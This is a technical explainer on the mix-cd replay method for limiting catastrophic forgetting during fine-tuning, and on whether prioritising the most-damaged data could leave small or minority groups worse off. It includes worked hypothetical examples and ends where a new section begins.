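# Whether replay aimed at the most-damaged data biases a fine-tuned model against minority groups

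## Forgetting, replay and minority groups

When engineers train an existing AI model further on new data, the model usually gets worse at some of what it could do before. They can limit this loss through replay, mixing examples from the earlier training in with the new ones. Some replay schemes concentrate on what the model has forgotten most, and researchers don't yet know whether that leaves small groups in the data worse off.

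In *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*, Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) trained mBART50, a model that translates 50 languages into English, on Danish, which it did not yet support. Its translations from some of the 50 languages got worse, some more than others. If there is room to replay only a few hundred old sentence pairs alongside the Danish ones, engineers could draw them evenly from all the old data or take most of them from the languages whose translations worsened most. Bai and colleagues' scheme, mix-cd, takes the second approach, and it gave better average results. They also warned of a possible bias that "cannot be detected merely with the prior task performance", and called for a study of minority regions of the data.

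### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of data, usually on a smaller and more specialised set. In both the original training and fine-tuning, a program feeds the model examples, computes a number called the loss, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, 2.30 when it is 0.1, and 0 when it is 1.

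During plain fine-tuning, only the new examples count towards the loss. If a model is fine-tuned on Danish, the loss reflects improvements in its Danish but not damage to its Estonian. Researchers call this damage to earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces research on it to McCloskey and Cohen (1989). In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a toy model of 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. As the model learned each task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

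Large models rarely fail so completely. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe forgetting in today's large models as a slow, hard-to-detect erosion of particular abilities. They adapted Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, to legal, tax and news work. Its average score across their benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9 and its factuality score from 76.2 to 73.7.

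The spread can be much wider in a small model. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on C-STANCE, a task of judging the stance of Chinese texts. At one learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change, the model lost 2.0 points on average over four unrelated tests and 9.6 points on the worst of them. These tests measure skills, so the results are not direct evidence about small slices of data or groups of people. They do show that forgetting is uneven, which replay aimed at the most-damaged data depends on.

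### Replay and its price

Replay puts the old data back into the loss. In the form that Marek and colleagues use, training minimises

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

where L_new is the loss on the new examples, L_replay is the loss on the old ones, and λ sets how heavily the old ones count. Many engineers just shuffle old and new examples into the same batches. The old examples may come from storage, from a fresh sample of the same source, or from the model itself, which can write text resembling its earlier training data before the fine-tuning starts. In the toy experiment, such self-written examples removed the forgetting entirely.

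With a fixed training budget, each replayed example takes the place of a new one. Bai and colleagues call the share of computation used for replay the mix ratio, β. At β = 0.1, a model trained on 1,000 examples sees 100 old ones and 900 new ones. The alternative is to keep all the new data and train for longer. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, put the number of training steps needed for this at 1/(1 − β) times the original, which means 11% more steps at β = 0.1 and twice as many at β = 0.5.

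Cho and colleagues measured the tradeoff between forgetting and learning with a fixed number of training examples. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 256 medical exam questions, then repeated the run after swapping 59 of them for old-task questions that the original model had answered. The swap reduced the worst loss on any of four unrelated tests from 1.56 points to 0.68, but it also reduced the gain in medical accuracy from 1.17 points to 0.49. Using stored examples with their original answers gave a worst loss of 0.88 and a gain of 0.98, both between those results. The figures average only two runs, and some of the protection may come simply from showing the model less medical data. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in training on medical text, where forgetting and adaptation both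 fall as the replay share rises from zero to half.

Replay does not always hurt learning of the new task. Kotha and Liang found that replaying general web text could improve performance on the new task as much as having 1.87 times as much new data would. The trade-off also depends heavily on the model's spare capacity. Marek and colleagues found that a model with spare capacity could learn Spanish without losing English, while a small model that had been trained for very long had to trade some ability in one language for ability in the other. When a model has little spare capacity, the choice of replay data therefore largely determines what it forgets.

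Sources seem to disagree about how common replay is. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* calls it "the most widely adopted defense" against forgetting, whereas Kotha and Liang write that it is "rarely done in practice" for supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind that uses worked examples. Much of the difference comes from the stage of training. Developers who continue pre-training on billions of words routinely use replay. In Chen and colleagues' project, for example, general-purpose replay data made up about a third of the 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in that stage.

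*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) gives a recipe for a later, smaller stage of training. This stage started from Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, and aimed to add Welsh, British cultural norms and skill at operating a computer terminal. About 25,000 of the 116,000 training examples, or 22%, were replay, drawn partly from Nemotron's original training data and partly from the unmodified model's own answers. Accuracy on grade-school maths held steady, at 93.6% before this stage and 94.0% after.

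An earlier trial on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron was less successful. Without replay of the model's own answers, its instruction-following score fell from 88.7 to 86.1 and its maths score from 85.8 to 81.7. When Drayson added replay built from chat and instruction-following prompts, instruction following recovered to 88.2 but maths stayed low at 81.1. The replay seems to have protected instruction following, which its prompts covered, but not maths. Other settings also changed between the runs, so they aren't strictly comparable.

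### Uniform and prioritised replay

In uniform replay, every old example has the same chance of being selected. A language that makes up 1% of the old data therefore makes up, on average, 1% of the replayed examples, however much the model's performance on it has dropped. Prioritised replay is more likely to select some old examples than others, and in the schemes discussed here those are the examples the model has forgotten most.

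The main argument for prioritising replay is that it saves computation. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, argue that a fixed mixture can waste computation on knowledge the model has kept anyway, while more vulnerable knowledge gets too little replay. But finding the damage also takes computation, because the model has to be run on old data to see what it now gets wrong. When Bai and colleagues counted that computation in their comparison of competing selective schemes, none clearly beat uniform replay.

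Whether replay is uniform also depends on the unit being sampled. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) uses replay in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and reward. The method stores the model's successful attempts, picks a stored problem at random, and then picks one of its solutions. Each problem is equally likely to be picked, so a given solution to a problem the model has seldom solved is replayed more often than a given solution to an easy one. Engineers could likewise pick a language at random and then a sentence in it, which would replay a rare language as often as French.

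Critics of narrow replay worry about the data outside its target. *RECALL* (2026), a study of robot-control models, compared replay of the full earlier dataset with replay of only the old examples relevant to the newly trained tasks. Performance on the other tasks slipped under the narrow version. Cho and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a language model after fine-tuning on the Chinese stance task. Accuracy on four tests outside the replay set fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 points with replay from a single old task, but rose by 0.9 points with replay from four old tasks.

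Neither experiment aimed its replay at the most-damaged data, so they show only the harm from thin coverage. A scheme that keeps measuring damage should start replaying a neglected region of the data if performance there deteriorates, whereas a scheme with a fixed target would not. This works only if the scheme measures enough examples from that region to detect the damage.

### What counts as a minority

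In the simplest sense, a minority group is a set of examples that makes up a small share of the data. Kotha and Liang cite Basque as 0.035% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. At that rate, a uniform draw of 10,000 examples would contain three or four in Basque. The set need not correspond to any group of people; it could consist of tax questions or very long sentences.

A demographic group consists of people who share a trait such as sex, ethnicity or skin tone, together with the examples that they wrote or that depict them. The group may or may not be small, and a model can serve women worse than men even when women make up half of the dataset or more. Researchers can check for such a gap only if someone has recorded the trait, which rarely happens for ordinary web text.

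Another category is examples that the model already handles badly. This set can be large, and it depends on the model as much as on the data, so it changes from one version of the model to the next. The categories overlap in the case of Welsh, which is the language of a particular people, is scarce online, and is difficult for the unmodified Nemotron, which answered only 54% of an elementary science test in Welsh correctly. Weather bulletins in a news archive, by contrast, might be rare but very easy. The difference between rare and badly handled examples matters for replay aimed at forgetting, because a model can only forget what it previously got right. A group with poor results from the start may therefore show little new damage and attract little replay.

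### What counts as bias

"Biased against" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a group ends up with lower accuracy than others, that it loses more accuracy than others during fine-tuning, or that it does worse than it would have under uniform replay. Some invented accuracy figures, in per cent, show how much the answer can depend on which meaning is used.

| | Before fine-tuning | After, with uniform replay | After, with prioritised replay |
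|---|---|---|---|
| Small language A | 60 | 53 | 56 |
| Small language B | 85 | 84 | 83 |
| All other languages | 80 | 75 | 77 |

Language A ends 3 points higher with prioritised replay than it would with uniform replay, even though it is still 21 points below the other languages and has lost 4 points while they have lost 3. Language B ends above the others and has lost the least, but its score is a point lower than it would be with uniform replay.

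Only the comparison with uniform replay tests the replay scheme directly. A group's low final accuracy may come from the base model, the model before the new round of fine-tuning. A large drop in accuracy may come from the new data, which could have hurt that group under any scheme. To isolate the scheme's effect, a researcher has to fine-tune the same base model twice, with the same new data and the same β, and change only how the old examples are chosen. Bai and colleagues made a similar comparison across the divisions of their own data. They found more even results with mix-cd than with uniform replay, and left small regions to later work.

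Studies that do look at particular groups often report only final accuracy or the size of the loss, because many of them were not about the choice of replay scheme. Small groups are also hard to measure. The Welsh science test has 50 questions, so one answer moves the score by two points, and a drop the size of language B's would not show up.

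## mix-cd, the replay scheme that raised the question

*Which Pretrain Samples to Rehearse when Finetuning Pretrained Models?* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) first described mix-cd. Bai and colleagues published a revised version under a new title in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They designed mix-cd for engineers who still have all the old data but can train on only a small part of it. Many earlier replay methods instead assumed a small store of old examples and ran the model on that store to choose among them.

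### Which examples count as damaged

The "cd" in the name stands for collateral damage. In a classification task, where each input x has one correct label y, an old example counts as collateral damage if

f(x) = y and f′(x) ≠ y

where f is the base model and f′ is the model partway through fine-tuning. An example that the base model already got wrong doesn't count, and neither does one that the fine-tuned model still gets right.

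An experiment in the 2024 version supports leaving out both kinds of example. Bai and colleagues started from uniform replay and found that discarding the old examples the base model had answered wrongly was enough to improve the balance between the old task and the new one. Discarding the examples that the fine-tuned model still answered correctly also raised performance on the old task considerably, and replaying only collateral damage, which leaves out both kinds, worked best.

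The 2024 version also had a confidence filter. It prioritized a damaged example only if the base model had been confidently right and the fine-tuned model was confidently wrong, on the theory that low-confidence examples are often mislabelled or unusually hard. The later version's algorithm has no such filter. This matters for groups whose examples a model predicts with low confidence, because the filter would have excluded more of them.

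Translation has no single correct answer, so the definition for generated text uses the loss instead. Bai and colleagues set a threshold at the 90th percentile of the base model's loss on the old data. An example counts as damaged if its loss is below this threshold under the base model and above it under the fine-tuned model.

Counting damaged sentences with a threshold is simple but coarse. With a threshold of 3.0, a sentence whose loss rises from 2.9 to 3.1 counts as damaged, but one whose loss rises from 0.5 to 2.8 does not. The tenth of the data that starts above the threshold can never count as damaged, however much its loss rises. If all 50 languages share one threshold, that tenth would probably come mostly from the languages that mBART50 translates worst. If 40% of a language's sentences start above the threshold, its measured damage rate can't exceed 60%.

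### Estimating damage without extra computation

The obvious way to find collateral damage is to run the current model on old examples until enough damaged ones turn up. Bai and colleagues tried this as mix-cd-exact, which worked well but took too much computation. If one old example in ten is damaged, finding 100 damaged ones takes about 1,000 forward passes, each of which runs the model on an example to get its prediction and loss. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters and takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. The 1,000 checks therefore take as much computation as training on about 333 more examples.

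The practical version, mix-cd, doesn't look for individual damaged examples. It estimates how common damage is in each bin, one cell of a division of the old data, and replays more from the bins where damage is common. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the old data into K bins, and record each bin's share of the data, P(k).
2. Set the estimated damage rate α̂(k) of every bin to 0.5, and set two counters for each bin, u(k) and n(k), to zero.
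3. Assemble a round of n training examples. A fraction 1 − β are new examples, drawn uniformly. The remaining fraction β are old examples, and the chance of drawing from bin k is proportional to α̂(k) · P(k).
4. Train on this mixture, noting which of the old examples the model now gets wrong although the base model got them right.
5. Add the number of old examples drawn from each bin to n(k), and the number of damaged ones among them to u(k). Set α̂(k) = u(k)/n(k) and go back to step 3.

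The estimate needs no extra forward passes because training on a replayed example already includes one. Mix-cd compares the prediction from that pass with the base model's prediction, which it assumes was saved during the earlier training. If it wasn't, engineers must run the base model once over the old data. Bai and colleagues argue that many later projects can reuse the results, and they note that the base model from one of their experiments had about 50,000 downloads in one month.

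In the first round all the estimated damage rates are equal, so mix-cd starts as uniform replay. Suppose the old data has five equally large bins with damage rates of 2%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 24%. Once the estimates are accurate, the worst bin supplies 60% of the replayed examples and the two least damaged bins supply 5% each, compared with 20% per bin under uniform replay. Damaged examples would make up 16.6% of the examples mix-cd replays, compared with 8% under uniform replay.

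The damaged share of the replayed examples is Σ P(k)α(k) under uniform replay and Σ P(k)α(k)² / Σ P(k)α(k) under mix-cd. The second is 1 + (σ/μ)² times the first, where μ is the average damage rate over the data and σ is the standard deviation of the rates across bins. If every bin has the same damage rate, σ is zero and mix-cd does no better than uniform replay. For mix-cd to double the damaged share, σ has to be as large as μ.

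The counters never reset during fine-tuning, so the estimates lag behind changes in the damage rate. If a bin's true damage rate is 10% for ten rounds and 40% for the next ten, and the program draws the same number of examples from it each round, the final estimate is 25%. The rule also gives no estimate for a bin the program hasn't drawn from, which matters most for small bins.

Another possible source of error is that the program measures damage on examples it also trains on. Repeated training may repair those examples while others in the same bin stay broken, which would make the estimate too low. To check this, Bai and colleagues compared mix-cd with a version that estimated the damage rates from held-out examples, which required extra forward passes. The two performed about equally well. The researchers suspect that the new data keeps causing fresh damage, so replaying an example rarely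 fixes its bin for good. The result is reassuring about overall performance, but a bad estimate for one small bin would hardly have changed the curves they compared.

### Choosing the bins

The choice of bins determines which differences in damage the scheme can respond to. Bai and colleagues divided the old data by the labels it came with, such as a sentence's language, a text's genre or a question's correct answer. They also sorted examples by the base model's loss and cut the list into five equal parts. Divisions can be combined, so that five loss bands and two answer types make ten bins. In their tests a combination beat any single division, particularly when the replay budget was small.

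Later work supports using loss to form the bins. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned an instruction-trained version of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, on chemistry text and measured the change in loss on 50,000 examples from the model's instruction training. The higher an example's loss had been under the pretrained model, before instruction training, the more the model forgot it.

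Bai and colleagues judged a division useful if damage was spread unevenly across its bins. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an even spread, which is zero when the damage is even and grows as it becomes less so, and kept divisions that scored above 0.01. On SQuADv2, a set of questions about short passages, they compared divisions by loss, genre, length and whether the passage contained the answer. Damage was most uneven when the data was divided by loss or answerability, and combining the two gave the best results.

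If the bins' damage rates are scaled to add up to one, two bins of equal size with hypothetical damage rates of 10% and 12% score about 0.004 and fail the threshold, while rates of 10% and 15% score about 0.02 and pass. With many bins, heavy damage to a single bin raises the score very little. If one language out of fifty had a damage rate one and a half times that of every other language, the score would be only about 0.002. The test selects divisions that make replay more efficient overall, and it can reject a division that would reveal disproportionate damage to one group.

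When the data has no useful labels, an algorithm can make the bins. Bai and colleagues tried K-means clustering, which groups examples with similar internal representations in the base model, and it worked as well as the natural labels. These clusters may or may not match a dialect, an ethnic group or any other category that someone might later want to check.

### The three experiments

Bai and colleagues tested mix-cd on three pairs of tasks.

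| Old task | New task | Model | Score on the old task | Main bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | SciTail: similar judgements about scientific statements | DistilBERT | Accuracy | Correct label and genre |
| SQuADv2: general questions about passages | BioASQ: questions about biology | RoBERTa | Share of answers that match exactly | Answerable or not |
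| Translation into English from 50 languages | Translation from Danish | mBART50 | Average loss over the old languages | Language |

MNLI has 393,000 training examples and SQuADv2 has 130,000. Each round of fine-tuning in those two experiments used 1,000 examples. The Danish experiment used 10,000 new sentence pairs per round and drew its replay data from 10,000 old ones, or about 200 per language if they were evenly spread. Bai and colleagues repeated each experiment five or ten times and varied β between 0.01 and 0.9. They plotted each method's performance on the old task against its performance on the new one.

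The researchers compared mix-cd with uniform replay and with two families of selective schemes. Offline schemes choose replay examples before fine-tuning starts, while online schemes score a batch of old examples during fine-tuning and train on the highest-scoring half. One online scheme favoured examples the model was uncertain about. Another, adapted from a method called Maximally Interfered Retrieval, favoured examples whose loss had risen most relative to the base model.

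mix-cd beat uniform replay in all three experiments. The offline schemes did worst, because they had to choose without knowing what the new task would damage. The online schemes did know, but they had to pay for their scores. If scoring takes one forward pass, then choosing one example out of every two costs two forward passes, or two-thirds as much as training on an example. A budget that would cover 100 uniformly chosen examples covers only 60 selected ones, which helps explain why none of these schemes clearly beat uniform replay.

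This was unsurprising in 2024. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, had trained ResNet50, an image classifier, on long streams of photographs. They stored every old image but limited training at each step. They estimated that keeping one whole benchmark in the cloud cost six cents a month, while a single training run on it cost about $100. On their larger dataset, they gave sampling methods that needed little computation 400 training iterations per step, and gave methods that needed extra forward passes 200. Under these limits, the methods with extra passes did much worse than uniform sampling.

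One alternative, drawing equally from every class, did help a little. It needs only the labels, and it gave an average accuracy 2.5 points higher than uniform sampling in one of the three settings that Prabhu and colleagues tested. mix-cd also uses information that requires no extra computation, but it keeps measuring damage during training instead of following a fixed rule.

Bai and colleagues also counted the damaged examples among those replayed. At every mix ratio, the damaged share was at least twice as high with mix-cd as with uniform replay. By the formula above, damage must have been very uneven across the bins. The scheme therefore finds more damage, as intended, which probably explains its better average scores. But the count doesn't show which groups the damaged examples came from.

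### Even bins and a possible bias

Bai and colleagues found more even results with mix-cd, which seem to conflict with their warning of a possible bias. The finding comes from an appendix that compares each bin's performance before and after fine-tuning, where they call non-uniform replay "the key to maintaining uniform performance across partitions". The warning appears in the limitations section and is based on the possibility that the scheme may favour the most damaged region.

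Both can be true, because Bai and colleagues measured evenness across the same bins they used to direct the replay. When one bin suffers more damage, the program replays more of it, and the gap between the bins shrinks. Within each bin, however, the program draws examples at random, so it doesn't favor the parts that suffered more damage.

Portuguese is one of mBART50's languages, and the translation experiment had a single bin for each language. Suppose fine-tuning on Danish badly damaged translation of European Portuguese but left Brazilian Portuguese, which made up most of the bin, almost intact. The bin's damage rate would be low, and the program would replay little Portuguese of either kind. It could replay less European Portuguese than a uniform draw would, while results across languages became more even. If the bin's damage rate were high, European Portuguese would gain from the extra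 replay even though nobody had labelled it separately.

The appendix is encouraging for groups that have their own bin, since it suggests that the scheme moves replay to where they need it. But most of the bins in these experiments were large. Each loss band holds a fifth of the data by design. MNLI's training set has three labels and five genres, so a bin for one combination of label and genre holds about 26,000 examples on average. The language bins are closest in size to the small groups at issue, but each would still hold 2% of the old data if it were split evenly.

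The bias could also go unnoticed in the old-task score, as warned, because that score is an average over all the old test data. If a group makes up 1% of the test examples and loses 20 points of accuracy, the average falls by only 0.2 points, and a small gain elsewhere can cancel it. Averages can obscure much larger losses too. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), fine-tuning damaged performance on at least one unrelated benchmark in 13 of 14 combinations of model and training task. One model's accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions. Improvements outnumbered losses across the full set of results, so the averages for each combination obscured such collapses. These losses affected whole skills, but averaging can obscure a small group's losses in the same way.

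A damage-led scheme also can't respond to forgetting that doesn't show up in its old data. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme reacts only to forgetting that raises the loss on the available replay data. The Danish experiment had about 200 sentence pairs per language, so it may have had few or no examples of some dialects and subjects.

### Whether anyone has run the missing test

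A direct test would define the groups independently of the bins. In the translation experiment, for example, researchers could let mix-cd use only loss bands and compare its results for each language with those of uniform replay at the same β. No published study appears to have done this for mix-cd as of early December 2026.

The nearest is a comparison by Zhang, Wu and Du (2026), in *NADS*, between mix-cd and their own method of choosing replay data. They wrote their own version of mix-cd because, they say, the original code was unavailable. They fine-tuned three recent models on programming problems, and in the replay runs they added 15,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 synthetic ones. The table gives the average percentage score on four tests of general ability: two of common sense, one of broad knowledge and one of mathematics.

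| Model | Before fine-tuning | No replay | Random replay | mix-cd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 43.0 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 47.2 | 40.3 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 63.1 | 57.5 | 57.7 | 60.8 |

mix-cd beat random replay on each of the four tests for each of the three models. On the new task, programming, it came out ahead of random replay for Llama and Gemma and about a point behind for Qwen. Since the models in the original experiments all had fewer than a billion parameters, this is useful evidence that aiming replay at forgotten examples also works in larger ones.

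However, it may not be quite the same scheme. Zhang and colleagues report that choosing the examples for mix-cd took 18 GPU-hours with Llama, on top of 23 for training, and 38 with Qwen, on top of 57 for training. The original was designed to choose them with almost no extra computation. Their version seems to have searched the pool for forgotten examples directly, which would make it more like mix-cd-exact.

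Zhang and colleagues also sorted the pool into clusters of similar examples and found that mix-cd's picks were spread widely across them, more evenly than those of their own method. This is some evidence against the worry that mix-cd uses its whole replay budget on one small part of the data. But the clusters were coarse, and a model can lose accuracy on a cluster even when many replay examples come from it. The published scores are only for whole benchmarks. For example, Zhang and colleagues report a single score for MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

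## A worked example of a small group under the mix-cd rule

The mix-cd sampling rule is simple enough that its effect on a small group can be worked out by hand. Most of the figures here are hypothetical. They illustrate what happens under particular conditions, not how common those conditions are.

### Size and damage

Under mix-cd, the chance of drawing from bin k is α(k) · P(k) / μ, where α(k) is the bin's damage rate, P(k) is its share of the old data, and μ is the average damage rate over all the old data. Under uniform replay the chance is just P(k). Dividing the first by the second gives the bin's replay relative to uniform replay:

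replay ratio = α(k) / μ

The bin's size cancels out of the ratio between its share of replay and its share under uniform sampling. Suppose one language makes up 1% of the old data and has a damage rate of 30%, while everything else has a damage rate of 10%. The average is 10.2%, so the language gets 2.9 times its uniform share, or 29 of every 1,000 replayed examples instead of 10. If its damage rate were 5%, it would get about 5. Being small therefore doesn't reduce a bin's relative share, and a small bin with a high damage rate gets more replay than it would under uniform sampling. Thede and colleagues plot the same ratio for the data sources in their own damage-led scheme, and it is higher for sources that are damaged more when there is no replay.

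The result depends on how a programmer reads one line of the pseudocode. In the 2024 version, Bai and colleagues give α̂(k) · P(k) as the chance of choosing an individual example. If every example had that weight, the bin's size would count twice, once in P(k) and again in the number of examples in the bin. If two bins held 1% and 99% of the data and had equal damage, the smaller one would get about 0.01% of the replay. Bai and colleagues almost certainly didn't mean this, since they describe the first round, when all the estimates are equal, as a uniform draw. But someone reimplementing the scheme from the pseudocode could make this mistake, and it would hurt small groups most.

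### Groups with low accuracy from the start

A group can have a low damage rate even if the model forgets much of what it knew about that group, because only examples the base model got right can count as damaged. The damage rate is the base model's accuracy on the group multiplied by the share of those correct answers that the model gets wrong after fine-tuning.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
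| Share of the old data | 5% | 95% |
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 50% | 95% |
| Share of right answers lost | 40% | 25% |
| Damage rate | 20% | 23.75% |
| Replay relative to uniform | 0.85 | 1.01 |

The minority has lost a larger share of its right answers than the majority has, but it gets 15% less replay than it would under uniform replay. It would have to lose 47.5% of its right answers to match the majority's damage rate. A group that started at 20% accuracy could lose every right answer and still have a damage rate of only 20%.

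Small groups probably reach this ceiling more often than large ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) links a language model's recall of facts to its size and to how often the topic appears in its training data, so rare topics tend to start with lower accuracy.

An image experiment in the 2024 version of mix-cd may show the effect of the ceiling. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs to identify bird species, and divided the ImageNet images into bands by the base model's loss. The middle band had the highest damage rate, probably because the base model had already misclassified many images in the highest-loss band, so those images couldn't count as damaged. On MNLI, the sentence-comparison task, the highest-loss band had the highest damage rate. Hard examples are also easier to forget, and in that experiment this evidently outweighed the ceiling.

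Guessing can also raise the damage rate of a group the model serves badly. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that two independent random guesses at a two-option question will be right first and then wrong 25% of the time. With MNLI's three labels, the figure is 22%. A group the model knows nothing about could therefore have a higher damage rate than the minority in the table. These rates are upper limits, because a fine-tuned model's guesses usually resemble its base model's.

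In translation, the loss threshold caps the damage rate of a badly translated language, but it can also raise that rate. Suppose 40% of one language's sentences start above the threshold and 25% start just below it, while for French both figures are 5%. If fine-tuning raises every loss just enough to push the borderline sentences over, the damage rate is 25% for the first language and 5% for French. If it raises every loss enough to push over all the sentences that started below the threshold, the rates are 60% and 95%. The threshold therefore favours the badly translated language when damage is mild and French when it is severe.

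### Absolute and relative loss

Whether the minority in the table has been treated unfairly depends partly on how one measures forgetting. Harmon and colleagues count answers that go from right to wrong as a share of all questions, which matches mix-cd's damage rate. Because this share can look small when the model had few right answers to begin with, they report it next to the maximum possible for that model. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026) instead divides the loss of accuracy by the initial accuracy, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses the same kind of relative score. The majority has lost more in absolute terms (23.75 points against 20), but the minority has lost more relative to its initial accuracy (40% against 25%).

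Psychologists have had the same argument about people. *Measuring forgetting*, a review of memory studies, describes experiments in which Slamecka and McElree had volunteers study lists either once or three times. Extra study raised the volunteers' starting scores but had little effect on how fast they forgot, so the two researchers concluded that groups with different starting levels could be compared directly. Loftus disagreed, and used radioactive decay as a model. A large lump of radioactive material loses more atoms in a day than a small one, even though each atom is equally likely to decay. If memories fade this way, the better learners will seem more forgetful on the absolute measure.

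The absolute measure is useful in practice. A bin's damage rate is the chance that an example drawn from it needs repair, so prioritising bins by this rate puts the most damaged examples into a fixed budget. The relative measure better reflects the experience of someone in the minority, for whom the model now gives two-fifths fewer right answers. But it isn't neutral either, because it depends on whether one counts right answers or errors. The minority's error rate has risen from 50% to 70%, while the majority's has risen almost sixfold, from 5% to 28.75%.

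The choice of measure doesn't affect a test of whether mix-cd leaves a group worse off than uniform replay would, because the group starts at the same accuracy in both runs and the two measures must agree on which run was worse. The choice matters when engineers decide which groups to prioritise. They could base the scheme on relative loss by dividing the number of damaged examples by the number the base model got right. In the table's example, the minority would then get 1.55 times its uniform share instead of 0.85. This would need no extra computation, because mix-cd already uses the base model's saved predictions, but the estimates would rest on fewer examples.

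### How a small bin can drop out

The example so far has assumed exact damage rates. In practice mix-cd estimates them from the replayed examples, and very few of those may come from a small bin. If the program draws two examples from a bin in the first round and neither is damaged, the estimated damage rate u(k)/n(k) is zero. The chance of drawing from that bin again is then also zero, so its counters never change and it gets no more replay, even if many of its examples are damaged later.

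With 1,000 new examples per round and a mix ratio of 0.1, the program replays about 100 old examples. The chance that none of them comes from a bin with share P is (1 − P)^100, and the chance that none is a damaged example from that bin is (1 − P · α)^100. When the true damage rate α is 30%, the possible outcomes of the first round are as follows.

| Bin's share of the old data | Not drawn | Drawn, but no damage found | Damage found |
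|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2% | 13% | 42% | 45% |
| 5% | 1% | 21% | 78% |
| 20% | 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

A bin with 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being excluded after one round, even though almost a third of its examples are damaged. For a bin with 20% of the data, the chance is about 0.2%.

If the program draws nothing from a bin, the estimate is zero divided by zero, and the pseudocode doesn't cover this case. A programmer might leave the estimate at its starting value of 0.5. If everything else has a damage rate of 10%, the missed bin would then get 4.8 times its uniform share in the next round. So a small group's replay could depend on whether the program happened to miss it or to draw one undamaged example from it.

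Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a related problem in reinforcement learning, which they call "old-mode starvation". A batch may by chance contain no examples of the old behaviour, so training on it resembles training on new data alone. Replay solves this by making old examples likely to appear in each batch. But their main analysis treats the old behaviour as a single block, so it doesn't cover a small group missing from the replayed examples.

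Dropping out seems unlikely to have affected the published mix-cd results. The main bins in the MNLI and SQuADv2 experiments were fairly large. The translation experiment had smaller bins but ten times as many new examples per round. At a mix ratio of 0.1, it would have replayed about 1,000 sentences, and a 2% bin with a 30% damage rate would then go undetected only about once in 400 runs.

The program that produced those results may also have differed from the pseudocode. Fine-tuning starts from the base model, so there is no damage at first, and the average damage rate over the first round may be low. If it were 3%, even a bin with a fifth of the data would have a 55% chance of showing no damage in 100 draws. Following the pseudocode literally would then routinely shut out large bins, which is hard to reconcile with the good results.

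The image experiment is stronger evidence. It used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as bins, but each round had only 1,200 new images and a mix ratio of 0.1, so it replayed about 120 images. The first round must have missed at least 880 classes, so the program almost certainly had some way of handling empty counters.

### Smoothing and minimum shares

In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), Schaul, Quan and colleagues addressed this problem for reinforcement learning. They trained game-playing programs by replaying the past moves whose results had differed most from the program's predictions. To save computation, they updated a move's priority only when they replayed it, so a move with a small prediction error on its first visit might effectively never be replayed again. They added a small constant to every priority so that none could reach zero, and gave new moves the highest priority so that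 each would be replayed at least once. Their method beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

The equivalent for mix-cd is to smooth the estimates:

α̂(k) = (u(k) + 1) / (n(k) + 2)

For a bin with no draws, this gives 0.5, the starting value that Bai and colleagues chose. One undamaged draw lowers it to 0.33, and two lower it to 0.25. After 98 undamaged draws it is 0.01, so the correction hardly affects a large bin.

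The drawback is that 0.5 may be far too high. Suppose 10% of the data is split into 50 tiny bins, the first round misses all of them, and the other 90% has a damage rate of 5%. The tiny bins would take 53% of the next round's replay. Engineers could avoid this by pulling estimates towards the average damage rate instead of 0.5. A bin with no draws would then get its uniform share.

Engineers could also reserve a minimum share of the replay budget, such as a fifth, for uniform draws and let mix-cd allocate the rest. Every bin could then still be sampled, but with 100 replayed examples per round, the uniform draws would reach a 1% bin only once every five rounds on average. At a damage rate of 30%, those draws would take about 17 rounds on average to find one damaged example in the bin, and the experiments in the 2024 version lasted five rounds.

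A minimum number of examples works better for small bins. With five draws per round at the same damage rate, the chance of finding no damage is 17% after one round and 3% after two. But five draws from each of 50 languages would take 250 examples, more than the budget of 100. With a budget this small, engineers have to merge bins, monitor only a few closely or replay more.

### How fast the scheme corrects its estimates

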